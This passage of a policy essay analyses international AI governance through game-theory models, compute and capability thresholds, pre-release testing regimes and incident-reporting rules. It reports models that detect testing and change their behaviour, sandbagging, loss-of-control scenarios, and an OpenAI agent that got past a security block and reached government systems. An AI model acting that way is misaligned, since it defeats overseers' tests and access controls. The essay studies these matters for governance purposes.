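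The table shows each country's outcome in each case, with losses as negative numbers. When only one country adopts, its result comes first.

| Case | Neither adopts | Only one adopts | Both adopt | Cost of non-coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local harm | −10, −10 | −3, −10 | −3, −3 | 0 |
| Spillover | −20, −20 | −25, −10 | −15, −15 | 10 |
| Weakest link | −10, −10 | −13, −10 | −3, −3 | 0 or 14 |
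| Shared format | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0 or 8 |

The last two rows have two possible losses because the countries might reach the good outcome without any agreement. If A and B happen to trust each other, or happen to use the same format, they lose nothing by choosing separately. In such cases, an agreement is valuable mainly because each government then knows what the other will do.

### A large loss does not guarantee a lasting agreement

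Losing a lot by failing to coordinate gives governments a motive to agree, but whether the agreement lasts depends on the type of game. If every number in the spillover case were a thousand times larger, the two countries would lose 10,000 by failing to coordinate, which should make them negotiate quickly. But the reward for cheating would also grow from 5 to 5,000, so the agreement would be no more stable than before. The shared format is worth far less, but nobody would have to police it.

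Cross-border harm doesn't always produce a dilemma. If the safeguard in the spillover case cost 8 instead of 15, each government would adopt it to avoid its own loss of 10, which would also protect its neighbour. If it cost more than 20, it wouldn't be worth adopting even jointly. The two countries need an agreement only if the cost is between 10 and 20, when both would gain from keeping the agreement but each would gain more by breaking it.

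For the same reason, greater danger does not always mean a greater loss from not coordinating. If the safeguard still costs 15 and each unguarded country harms itself and the other equally, the safeguard isn't worth its cost when the harm to each is below 7.5. As the harm rises from 7.5 towards 15, the loss from not coordinating climbs to nearly 30. Above 15, the loss drops to zero because each government has enough reason to act alone. A government convinced that its own companies' models could cause a disaster at home might therefore regulate them strictly without waiting for others.

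In the weakest-link case, by contrast, even a very frightened government can't protect itself and can only try to get the other government to act.

### Can companies escape strict rules by moving?

Regulatory arbitrage can turn a purely local problem into a prisoner's dilemma. In the first case, each country loses 10 without the safeguard, and the safeguard costs 3. Now suppose that if only one country requires the safeguard, companies worth 8 move from there to the other. The country that requires it loses 11, while its neighbour loses 10 from accidents but gains 8 in business, for a net loss of 2. If both require it, each loses 3. Each government is therefore better off not requiring the safeguard, whatever the other does, so neither requires it and both lose 10.

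This happens only if the companies that would move are worth more to the country than the safeguard, which is worth 7 after its cost. If the companies were worth 5, both governments would keep the rule. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how easily AI companies can relocate.

Most of the evidence on what countries lose without coordination is indirect. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) states that private AI companies can generally relocate easily, so a national rule could lead to competition between regulators without making AI any safer. Marwala expects some developers who find safety audits too burdensome to move to countries with fewer restrictions. The ITU says cooperation reduces the risk that developers and cloud providers will make such moves. These arguments about incentives are reasonable, but they don't show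 how many companies have moved or would move.

The location of leading AI developers doesn't show whether companies seek out weak rules. The United States produces the most notable models and has no comprehensive federal AI law, but it also has by far the most investment. China, which has detailed rules on algorithms and chatbots, comes second, and many countries with hardly any AI rules have produced no notable models. Weak rules are probably not much use to a developer without chips, electricity and engineers.

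A developer can also keep its staff in place and rent computing power in another country, which is much quicker than moving an office. This kind of arbitrage would be hard to see in statistics on where companies are based.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) treats regulatory arbitrage as a contest in which governments and companies both act strategically. In its simple model, a government first decides whether to regulate conduct that it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then either adapt their products or try to escape the rule. Finally, the government either tolerates some evasion or extends its rule beyond its borders. The EU's AI Act takes the last option by also covering companies based elsewhere that sell their systems in the EU.

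This threat is believable because few companies want to give up a market as large as Europe's. It would work less well for a small country. It also does little against harms that don't depend on a sale in Europe, such as a virus that someone abroad made with the help of a model never offered there.

Extending rules abroad creates another loss, because if ten governments do it, one product has to comply with ten sets of rules. Lancieri therefore describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Governments may try to escape it by harmonising their rules in clubs of countries with similar interests, but he expects differing interests and high stakes to hinder this and push countries towards isolation. Marwala adds that large companies can afford lawyers for dozens of regulatory systems and start-ups often can't, so fragmentation may strengthen companies that are already dominant.

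Competition between governments can also push standards up, for instance if a government uses strict testing to advertise its companies' products as trustworthy.

### Five conditions that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues wrote about companies that might cut corners on safety to release a product first, but their analysis also applies to governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pressure on countries, which may have to choose between advancing their own AI industry and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think others are not adopting comparable measures.

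Their model has two players, each of which can cooperate or defect. Let *a* be what a player gets if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

The five conditions follow from this inequality. High trust means a higher *p*. Shared upside means mutual cooperation is worth more, which raises *a*. Low exposure means a player loses less if it cooperates and the other doesn't, which raises *b*. Low advantage means a player gains less by exploiting the other's cooperation, which lowers *c*. Shared downside means everyone does worse if nobody cooperates, which lowers *d*.

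With the earlier numbers, the inequality gives different results for the two types of game. In the weakest-link case, *a* is −3, *b* is −13, and *c* and *d* are both −10, so a government should adopt the safeguard if it is more than 30% confident that the other will. In the spillover case, *a* is −15, *b* is −25, *c* is −10 and *d* is −20. Defecting is then better by 5 for every value of *p*, so a government does better by defecting even if it is certain that the other will adopt the safeguard.

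Reassurance can therefore be enough for a weakest-link problem. A government's required confidence that the other country will also adopt the safeguard equals the safeguard's price divided by the harm. If the price is 3, raising the harm from 10 to 30 lowers the required confidence from 30% to 10%. Countries can also reduce their exposure by moving in stages. If the harm is 10 and A pays for half of the safeguard, then continues only if B does the same, A risks wasting only 1.5 and the confidence it needs falls from 30% to about 18%.

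To resolve a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to make cheating less attractive than complying. In the spillover case, a penalty of more than 5 would be enough, or more than 10 if the other country detects only half of violations. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose certifying whole jurisdictions against minimum standards for advanced AI. Certified countries could be required to restrict trade with uncertified ones, so countries that stayed out would lose business.

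Askell and colleagues make the general point that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not always true.

Repetition also helps. Suppose A and B face the spillover case every year, and each promises to keep its safeguard only as long as the other does. A country that cheats gains 5 in the first year and loses 5 every year after. If it values each year more than half as much as the year before, it loses more than it gains by cheating. However, the paper points out that very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a one-time game. A government that expects a decisive lead within a year may not care much about retaliation after that.

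Close competition also makes cooperation harder, because a little cheating might be enough to take the lead. Different beliefs about the risk have the same effect. If B thinks the harm in the weakest-link case is 2 and not 10, it won't spend 3 to prevent it, however much it trusts A. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists insufficient agreement about risks among the gaps that international governance has to fill. Sharing evidence about a danger can therefore help cooperation as much as negotiating the rule.

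Cooperation may be easier than the model suggests. The model assumes that going first brings a real advantage, but the paper cites studies finding that companies that enter a market later often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If this is true of AI, governments give up less by waiting for tests.

In the model, cooperation is also all or nothing, and each side can see what the other has done. A real government might adopt a test but only partly enforce it, or break an agreement because it misunderstood the requirements. Its partner would then have to decide whether to treat this as cheating, which is why verification comes up so often in proposals for AI agreements.

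Countries lack one restraint that companies have, because no regulator has comparable power over them. Drug companies also profit from being first, but Askell and her co-authors argue that regulation, liability and market forces keep them from racing to release unsafe medicines by making them pay for much of the harm they cause. Governments have to create their own penalties or rely on agreements that don't need any.

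### AI safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of disease as global examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Ocean fish stocks don't qualify because one country's catch leaves fewer fish for others. Satellite networks don't either, because their owners can refuse service.

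A low risk of AI disaster meets both conditions. If the leading developers become less likely to cause a catastrophe, people in Chile benefit too, and nobody could exclude them. Each country and company may therefore leave the effort to others, and the world would end up with less safety than people want.

Many of the things that produce AI safety are not public goods. Testing a frontier model requires scarce chips and specialists. A method for making models more reliable may also make them more capable, so a government might keep it secret to protect its lead. Blomquist and colleagues see this as a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of abilities with military uses.

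How much free-riding damages a public good depends on how individual contributions combine. For some goods, only the total matters. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country doesn't emit helps the climate by the same amount, and each country is tempted to let others cut emissions instead. The spillover case has the same structure.

For other goods, only the best effort matters. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to stop models from helping with biological weapons and publishes it, nobody else needs to discover it. A single rich country might pay for the research because it expects to gain enough from the result. Blomquist and her co-authors use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with the resources and incentive to provide a public good regardless of what others contribute. The United States or China could fund some safety research this way without a treaty.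 But Blomquist and her co-authors warn that great powers acting alone may also intensify the race between them, which would undo part of the benefit.

With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful contributor provides. Airport security is an example, because a bomb that gets through a careless airport can explode on a plane bound for a careful one. Countries are less tempted to free-ride on such a good, since a country that does nothing removes its own protection along with everyone else's. Extra effort by the strongest country doesn't help. If A spent 30 on its safeguard instead of 3 while B spent nothing, A would still suffer the full loss.

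Weakest-link problems get harder as the number of countries grows. Suppose a country relies on ten others and thinks each is 90% likely to adopt the safeguard, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten adopt it is about 35%, just above the 30% the country needs. With twelve others, the chance falls to 28%, and the country should not pay for the safeguard. Every government might be willing to cooperate and still decide against the safeguard because too many others are involved. This favors starting with the few countries whose companies build frontier models, provided no other country could let the harm out.

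When shared protection depends on the least protected country, uneven capacity can undermine it even if every country means well. Suppose the safeguard costs A 3 but costs B 12, because B has to hire foreign experts and build a laboratory. B would rather accept an expected loss of 10. If A pays 3 towards B's costs on condition that B adopts the safeguard, A spends 6 in total and B spends 9, and both are better off than with no safeguard. A rich country that pays to train a poorer country's inspectors may therefore be protecting itself.

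## Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release

A virus made with the help of one country's AI model could spread to every other country, so each government has a reason to care whether foreign developers test their models before release. A shared norm would need a short list of intolerable harms, a way to decide which models are powerful enough to worry about, and tests for developers to run. Governments have made the most progress on the list of harms.

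### Four extreme risks

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, makes one of the broadest claims of agreement so far. It finds that the governments it covers increasingly take complementary approaches to four dangers: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion and loss of control. The report covers the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), an announcement by ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the launch.

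Cyber escalation is the risk that advanced models could find software flaws and carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help. The worry about weapons is that models make expertise easier to obtain. ICT4Peace mentions evidence that non-experts using advanced models can produce laboratory protocols of nearly expert quality. Mass persuasion means influence campaigns on a larger scale than earlier propagandists could manage. Loss of control could involve a system that copies itself, acquires resources or deceives its testers, until nobody can stop it.

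*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, overstates the agreement by describing these as risks that nobody disputes, since it also calls loss of control the most debated of the four.

Biological and chemical weapons are the least disputed risk. Almost no government dissents, as GCSP notes, and an epidemic could easily spread back to the country that started it. Cyberattacks are somewhat harder to agree on, because many governments that want to keep criminals from using AI to break into hospitals also run hacking operations of their own. Disagreement about loss of control is mostly about facts. No government wants a system that it can't switch off, but some doubt that anyone will build one soon. Mass persuasion is the hardest to agree on, because governments have different views of which messages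 count as manipulation.

Existing rules suggest a similar ranking. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not persuasion. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 guide to complying with the AI Act, includes all four risks. China's national framework covers catastrophic risks, though the country's more detailed content standards put political stability first. The main US order on testing, from June 2026, deals only with cyber capabilities, so Washington's benchmark covers a different danger from the one governments dispute least. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities.

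Strategic Foresight Group proposes a global compact to prevent just two "ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that could lead to irreversible loss of human control. The group presumably included loss of control, despite the debate about it, because nobody could undo it.

Evidence against convergence also comes from the report's principal author, Sundeep Waslekar. In an interview published by Fudan University (2026) in March, four months before the launch, he argued that Western countries and the Global South worry about different AI risks and that this had hindered cooperation. The report itself says that a country's view of the risks depends on how far it has developed or commercialised AI. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the report concludes that AI safety governance is becoming "increasingly multipolar" and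 is not settling on one regulatory model. The governments' lists of worries overlap, but they may not give those worries the same priority.

### Which models the rules cover

Most rules first use training compute to decide which models to test, because testing every small chatbot for its knowledge of viruses would waste money. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and it gives a rough idea of a model's abilities.

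The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and most others are about ten times higher. According to GCSP, South Korea's AI Framework Act and its implementing decree use roughly 10<sup>26</sup> as a reference point, along with a system's capability and its impact on society. GCSP also reports that the framework from China's standards committee, TC260, has a separate tier for advanced systems near the same figure. California's SB 53 also uses 10<sup>26</sup>. In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which is intended to set a comparable threshold. Waslekar suggests that countries could agree on a level between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>.

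The 10,000 chips from the earlier example would need almost ten months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be above the EU's threshold but below South Korea's reference point, so its developer could have duties only in the EU. Every model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP exceeds both, so the gap matters little for the most capable models, which worry governments most.

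A bigger problem is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Suppose researchers find ways to halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2029 and fall below the EU's threshold in 2030, though it would be no less dangerous. Meanwhile, as developers' budgets grow and chips improve, more models that pose little danger exceed the threshold and take up regulators' time.

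Training compute also doesn't measure every source of a model's ability. A developer can get better results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, or by training a small model on a large model's answers. The latest Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the best models with downloadable weights 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. An ability that first appears in a huge, closely guarded model may therefore soon appear in one that anyone can run.

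Regulators can partly address outdated thresholds by updating them. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and Strategic Foresight Group wants any international threshold reviewed as algorithms improve.

The US government assesses capabilities directly. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on a classified benchmark of its cyber abilities. According to the Center for American Progress, the finished framework describes models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models". This definition won't become outdated the way a FLOP count does, but which models it covers depends on the meaning of "today's". If the comparison moves with the frontier, a model that equals the leaders of 2026 could escape the rules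 in 2028 even though it can do the same damage.

A capability threshold measures danger better than a compute threshold does, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it is above the threshold. Compute is useful for deciding which models to test. A sensible shared rule would probably use both, as South Korea's appears to.

### What an evaluation does

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. For biological weapons, testers first identify what usually stops a would-be attacker, such as not knowing why an experiment failed. They then test the model on the skills such an attacker would lack, using a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks), and compare its score with that of human experts. Bengio and colleagues report that models have already surpassed PhD-level experts on some biochemical benchmarks.

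A high score does not show that a novice could use the model's advice. Some evaluators therefore run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. If 10 of 100 volunteers complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task using only the internet, and 25 of another 100 complete it with the model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

The result depends on which version of the model the volunteers use. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users often find ways around the refusals. Evaluators can test a version without safeguards to see what the model can do, then separately try to break the safeguards. If the developer plans to publish the weights, evaluators also need to test the model after retraining it for harm, because anyone who downloads it could do the same. Access to tools can also change the result, so Bengio and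 colleagues want evaluation reports to record the exact version, the setup and the method testers used to draw out the model's abilities.

Someone then has to decide how much uplift is acceptable. A company that tolerates at most 10 points would have to add safeguards or withhold the model in the example, while one that tolerates 20 points could release it. Two governments could likewise accept the same study and reach opposite decisions.

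Cyber evaluations are often simpler because a model either breaks into a practice network or doesn't, and software can check the result. That may be another reason the US government started with them.

Laboratory results from all these tests often don't carry over to the real world, which is a serious weakness. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The testing organisation Apollo Research did not consider its results reliable evidence of how well aligned Anthropic's Claude 4.6 was, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. A high score is more informative than a low one, because a model may hide an ability but can't easily fake one it lacks.

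### From company promises to law

The 16 companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 included most of the leading American developers, as well as Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the UAE. They agreed to set limits on risk, but each company could choose its own.

Since then, developers have published frameworks that describe which abilities would worry them and how they would respond. Lawmakers have made parts of this compulsory. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks. A company that signs the EU's code of practice also promises to write a safety framework, assess its model for the four dangers and send a report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the European market. Signing is optional, and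 Meta declined, but the duties in the Act apply either way. Even the code, which has the most detailed rules, sets no common standard for acceptable risk and leaves each company to propose and justify its own criteria.

South Korea's law requires developers of covered systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. This requirement is broader but less specific than a test before release.

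China has both the content testing described earlier and a separate kind of testing for extreme risks. For the latter, GCSP points to a framework that the Shanghai AI Lab developed with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, which requires tests of dangerous capabilities before release. TC260's standards take a similar approach. But the laboratory's framework binds only those who adopt it, so a Chinese developer seems to face firmer requirements on what its model says about Taiwan than on whether the model can help someone make a virus.

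The evidence for the UAE is weaker still, because the framework that GCSP describes belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, rather than the government. The framework increases scrutiny as a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds. G42 is very important to AI in the UAE, but counting its policy as a government rule overstates the agreement between states.

The summits did little to turn the Seoul promises into shared rules. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, with 28 signatories, focused on safety, while the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. At the New Delhi meeting, the American delegation advocated "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Less than four months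 later, the same administration set up its own testing programme.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the evaluations. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework.

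Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Because that release is limited, the public may have to wait longer.

The trusted partners are meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, a utility or a bank can use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals get the same tool. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

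A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, which led to the worldwide shutdown described earlier. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the ban applied even to foreign employees of American companies and to cyber defenders in partner countries. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the ban was the first time the United States had enforced export controls to restrict access to an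 AI model.

Think tanks with different politics made similar criticisms of the ban. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes it as the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. The Center for American Progress calls the resulting system "voluntary" in name only. They have a point, because a developer now knows that the government can cut off access to its model, but not which test result would lead it to do so.

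The government has also kept the framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. The secrecy hinders convergence as well as accountability. GCSP calls the June order a template that other governments can adapt, but they can't adapt a framework they haven't read or repeat a classified benchmark.

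Later in September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord set no dates, so the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that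 the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This goal is close to the concern about loss of control, which the June order did not mention. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is also considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

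The table compares the main arrangements.

| Place | Models covered | Testing before release | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Set by a classified cyber benchmark | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Voluntary, but the government has used export controls |
| EU | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | Law, with an optional code |
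| South Korea | Around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, plus capability and social impact | Risk assessment throughout the system's life | Law |
| China | A tier near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the national framework | Content tests, with extreme-risk tests in a laboratory's framework | Firmer for content than for extreme risks |
| UAE | Capability thresholds set by G42 | More scrutiny as thresholds are passed | Company policy |

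### What scientists from rival countries agree on

Scientists have gone further than governments in describing what good tests would involve. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting in Singapore in May. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and people from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes.

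Several developers say their evaluations can no longer rule out a "high" risk that people will misuse their models for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues write that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. Their research priorities include uplift studies, harder cyber tests, evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and secure access for independent testers. The seven policy areas they set out include weapons, cyber misuse and loss of control, but none is devoted to mass persuasion.

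Bengio and colleagues also explain why competitors might share this work. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety, since neither gains much advantage by keeping safety information to itself. The researchers think the same is true of some risk evaluations and carefully defined risk thresholds, which companies and governments may want to share even with rivals.

The Singapore Consensus does not say how much uplift is too much. It lists agreed risk thresholds among the subjects that need more research, and describes itself as "not a policy document". A Huawei engineer who contributes to it does not commit the Chinese government to anything. The organisers also invited people to a meeting on AI safety, so the participants were probably more worried about these risks than the average developer or official.

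The International AI Safety Report has more official support, with the backing of 29 national governments. It reviews the evidence on all four dangers, among others, but does not tell governments which policies to adopt. Together, the two documents show that experts from rival countries can agree on what the dangers are and on how much the tests leave out. Agreement about the gaps in testing makes it harder for a government or company to present a single test that found no danger as proof of safety.

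Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes an earlier meeting in Venice, where a smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists called on states to require regular tests and independent audits before deployment. They also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Above those levels, states could require a developer to have independent experts approve its safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause harm, before training the model further or deploying it. States would keep their own frameworks but work towards recognising one another's.

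Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang took part in Venice and later sat on the steering committee in Singapore. Many more companies and officials supported the later document, which would require much less of governments. The two documents had different purposes, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the usual pattern that broader agreement means agreeing to less.

### How deep does the agreement go?

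Governments describe dangerous capabilities in fairly similar terms, at least for weapons and cyberattacks, but they impose different legal duties on developers. A developer that skips the tests may break the law in the EU, while in the United States the federal government offers testing that developers can decline.

Testing practices differ less across countries than the laws do. Capability evaluations are now "almost ubiquitous", according to Bengio and colleagues, though "with greatly varying levels of rigor". Most leading developers test their models whether or not the law requires it. But this is weak evidence that governments have coordinated. Companies may test because they promised to in Seoul, because customers ask or because they want to avoid a scandal. Governments may have responded independently to the same new models at the same time. The United States rejected global governance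 in February and introduced tests in June, which looks more like solving its own problem than joining a shared norm.

The clearest sign of coordination between Washington and Beijing concerns access to models. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP. The promise doesn't commit them to common tests, but the protocol could eventually lead to some, because both governments would need a way to tell which models are dangerous enough to restrict.

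A sceptic could call this agreement in name only, because governments can all say they support testing without changing how their developers behave. If testing is voluntary and nobody has set a pass mark, no model can fail. A company can run a weak test, or run a good one, find that its model gives terrorists a lot of help, and release it anyway.

For biological weapons, I think this objection mostly succeeds.

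This is a weakest-link problem, so refusing to release a model in one country achieves little if a company elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally capable one. In the earlier example, a government's 10-point limit would not protect it if its neighbour allowed 20 points.

The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where a test can be useful even if no model ever fails it. If testers find that a model can break into a widely used operating system, the software's maker can fix the flaw before the model's release. The 30 days of access in the June order give defenders this head start without requiring agreement on how much hacking ability is acceptable. Foreign users of the software also benefit if they receive the patch in time.

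Voluntary tests can also become compulsory. Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California made this a legal duty about a year and a half later. The change was easier because the companies affected had already written their frameworks. The White House Accord might also become compulsory, but Congress or the administration could just as well let its deadlines pass without consequences. An early sign will be whether the auditors publish anything that a foreign government could use.

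The June ban on Anthropic's models showed that a government can act quickly against a model that worries it, even when testing is officially voluntary. But other governments learned nothing about where the limit was, and a rule that nobody outside Washington can predict is a poor basis for a shared norm.

Governments could start to improve on this by accepting the same measurements, even if they set different pass marks. If Britain and South Korea both trusted a study that found 15 points of uplift, each could apply its own limit without repeating the work, and each would know exactly where the other disagreed. Agreeing on the measurement would also make it much easier to negotiate whether the limit should be 10 or 20 points. Joint testing has its own security risks, however, particularly if it reveals how to misuse a model.

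Countries without frontier developers could add some pressure for testing. Strategic Foresight Group argues that those with large markets, public contracts or digital infrastructure can require safety certificates for the AI systems they import. A developer that wanted to sell to Brazilian hospitals and South African banks would then have a commercial reason to pass a test, even if its own government never required one. This works for models that companies sell as a service but does little about weights that anyone can download, so a common limit is most urgent among the few countries whose developers might publish a model capable of helping with a biological weapon.

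## Reporting AI incidents and warning other governments

Tests before release miss some dangers, so governments also need to learn quickly when a model in use causes harm or nearly does. That requires norms for companies to report serious incidents to their own government and for governments to warn each other. Several places already have laws on company reporting. Governments have barely begun to warn each other, and the main attempt is a channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

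### What a report or warning needs

News of an AI incident can spread very slowly when nobody has agreed who should be told. In June 2026, a security measure blocked an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) while it was collecting Australian health data. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, the agent found a way past the block, obtained internal files and tried to write to a server.

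Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. The agent reached four government systems on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing its models' earlier activity after a separate break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that handles Medicare payments. Staff checked that inbox once a day. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for cyber defence, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details a week later.

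Detection therefore took roughly eight weeks, OpenAI's decision to tell Australia took almost four weeks, and getting the email to the right agency took five days. OpenAI says that it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

A reporting rule needs a definition of an incident, a deadline, a trigger that starts the deadline, and a named recipient. If the trigger is reasonable suspicion, a company can't wait for a complete investigation before reporting. A deadline and a named recipient would have saved Australia most of those five days. The rule also needs to protect secrets, because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and companies will disclose less if they expect their reports to become public.

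Like incident reports, warnings between governments need a recipient, protection for secrets and an enforceable deadline, but all three are harder to provide. The recipient has to be an office staffed at night, the secrets may include intelligence methods, and no court can fine a government for missing a deadline.

Much of the work of incident reporting can happen in advance. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers decide beforehand which events count as incidents, then promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The proposal draws on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research.

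### What companies have to report

The table compares the main rules. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, takes effect in January 2027.

| Rules | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; stolen weights or loss of control that leads to harm such as death or injury; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases |
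| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | State government |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of rules protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as stolen weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | AI Office |
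| China's 2025 measures on cybersecurity incidents | Network incidents above a set severity, whether or not AI was involved | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Regulators or police |

GCSP sees convergence on the principle that companies must not conceal serious AI safety issues. GCSP is right about the principle, but reporting duties differ a good deal. China's cybersecurity rules set by far the shortest deadlines, but these depend on damage to networks or data, so they would not apply to a model that deceived its testers without damaging anything. GCSP adds that China's AI frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents, but it gives no deadline.

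GCSP also lists theft of model weights among the incidents that California's law, SB 53, covers. But Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the theft counts only if it leads to harm. A developer may well notice that someone has copied its weights but have no way to see what the thief does with them. Deception of the developer is the only SB 53 trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm. The EU Act also mostly requires harm to have occurred, but developers that have signed the stricter code of practice must report a theft to the EU within five days of discovering it, even though they might not have to report it to California.

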